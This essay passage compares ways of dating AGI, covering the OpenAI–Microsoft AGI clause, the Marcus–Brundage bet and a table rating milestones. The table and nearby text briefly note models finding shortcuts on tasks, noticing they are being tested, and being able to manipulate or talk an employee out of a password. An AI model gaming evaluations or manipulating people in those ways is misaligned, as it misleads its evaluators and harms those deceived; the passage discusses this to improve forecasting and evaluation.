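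### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a definition of AGI had direct commercial consequences. Under their partnership, which began in 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. In Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison follows the clause through four stages:

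1. OpenAI's charter defined AGI in general terms, without saying how anyone would check.
2. A 2023 agreement reportedly set the threshold of about $100 billion in profits, the maximum due to OpenAI's earliest investors.
3. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
4. In April 2026 the companies replaced the remaining payments that depended on AGI with payments on a fixed schedule.

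Someone would have had to judge whether a system could generate the profits, because the reported condition was the ability to generate them, not the profits themselves. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration, according to Fortune (2025). Neither company was a neutral judge, because OpenAI could have gained by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by disputing the claim.

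Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published that October, revenue sharing would continue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it was removed. The two companies had tried a general definition, a financial threshold and a panel of judges before settling on a fixed date.

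### The Marcus–Brundage bet

A list of tasks is more specific than a definition of AGI, and it can be checked before the economy changes. In December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage agreed on such a list in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus is sceptical of current AI, and Brundage had recently left OpenAI, where he advised on readiness for AGI. If AI can do at least eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even.

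The tasks are:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction
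- write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, so he can win only if the judges accept its work on at least one of the three prize-level tasks. Work on those three counts only if AI does it with little or no human involvement. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if AI transformed office work.

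Marcus and Brundage separate ability from adoption. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has found it worth attempting. They exclude physical tasks and do not allow ten unrelated systems to do one task each. A jointly chosen panel will decide, which may take months.

In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That year Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. AI has since made progress relevant to at least two of them. GPT-6 Astra did well on the games of ARC-AGI-3, though these are much simpler than most video games. OpenAI's unreleased model wrote computer-checkable versions of many of its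 own proofs, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Neither result settles whether AI can do the task, and the tasks that require prize-level work look harder to judge because critics disagree about which human novels deserve a Pulitzer.

Even predictions about concrete tasks can be hard to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* describes a similar exercise, in which its author made ten predictions about games, logistics, video and mathematics, and scored them in August 2026 with help from AI models. A mathematical prediction that had seemed clearly fulfilled turned out to be ambiguous.

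### The milestones compared

The table rates the main milestones on five criteria. Warning time is the likely interval between the milestone and large effects on the world. Most entries are judgements that forecasters could reasonably dispute.

| Milestone | Warning time | Ease of resolution | Resistance to gaming | Dependence on deployment | Coverage of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | Years | Easy | Low: surface cues, leaked answers | None | Almost none |
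| Five-minute Turing test | Years, but the length is unknown | Easy | Low: a persona prompt can decide it | None | Impersonation and fraud |
| Two-hour test with expert judges | Unknown; could come after large effects | Hard: somebody must organise it | Moderate | None | Deception, some reasoning |
| Eight-hour time horizon at 80% success | Probably months to years | Moderate: long tasks are scarce | Moderate: models find shortcuts | None | Autonomous work in software |
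| Automated coder or AI researcher | Possibly short | Hard: the data are inside companies | Low if companies grade themselves | Only within AI companies | Rapid gains in capability |
| Samples of paid work | Months to years | Moderate: experts must grade | Good if the projects stay private | None | Little |
| Persuasion and business trials | Varies | Moderate | Moderate: models may notice the test | None | Manipulation, dishonest dealing |
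| Coffee test | Could come after large effects | Easy | Good in unfamiliar homes | None | Little |
| Marcus–Brundage list | Varies by task | Moderate: judges have discretion | Good with new material | None | Little |
| LEAP's definition of AGI | Probably short | Moderate: a panel votes | Moderate | Some: it must be on sale | Indirect |
| Revenue or adoption | Little | Easy | Moderate: prices and definitions matter | High | Almost none |
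| 30% growth or a jump in energy use | None | Easy, but only afterwards | High | Complete | Only harm that follows growth |

The milestones that are hardest to fake tend to come last. A company cannot fake 30% growth in world output by choosing a benchmark that flatters its model. Early milestones would be equally trustworthy only if outsiders had private tasks and access to the best internal models, as METR had at Anthropic.

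No single milestone is a good measure of danger. A long time horizon would show that a model could carry out a complicated attack, but a persuasion trial would better test whether it could talk an employee out of a password. Forecasters worried about a particular harm should ask about the abilities it requires, even if those abilities have little economic value.

### Objections to any single milestone

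The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a threshold. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that reaching a given level of capability will not produce sudden effects, because organisations take years or decades to put a technology to use. An announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments little guidance on what to do. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear weapons, whose arrival was unmistakable and had immediate consequences.

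Their argument is convincing for hospitals, law firms and most of the economy. It applies less well to AI research, where a developer can start using a better research agent the same day it builds one, and to attackers, who do not wait for regulators or retrain staff.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to the economic milestones for a different reason. In their reply to the San Diego scholars, they argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that defining it by economically useful work changes its meaning. This is a fair objection to the definition, but a forecaster interested in jobs can ask about jobs directly without using the term.

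In August 2026, Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors published "The next Turing tests" in *Science*. According to a University of Cambridge summary, *Beyond the Turing Test* (not the earlier essay of the same title on job interviews), they want to stop asking whether AI can imitate, match or replace a human. They propose asking instead whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role, whether working with it makes people more capable or more dependent, and whether its use benefits society as a whole. Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl draw a related lesson from a Cambridge conference on the same theme. In *From Imitation to Insight*, they want several kinds of test, including tests of how a model learns under constraints and of the process behind its answers.

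These proposals would be more useful than any date for AGI to a hospital choosing an AI system. They are harder to turn into forecasts, because it may take years to establish whether a tool has made doctors more dependent, and the answer will vary between hospitals.

Forecasters can address the objection to a single ladder of progress by dating several milestones separately. This can also let them check part of a disagreement about the distant future much sooner. LEAP's median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, while Kokotajlo's median forecast was that AI would complete year-long tasks at the same success rate by mid-2028. In May 2026, METR estimated that the leading model could complete tasks of 3 hours 6 minutes with 80% success. If that length doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours by about the end of October 2026, and if it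 doubled every seven, by about February 2027. Passing eight hours on either date would show that the experts had been too cautious about software, decades before anyone could check their forecast of AGI.
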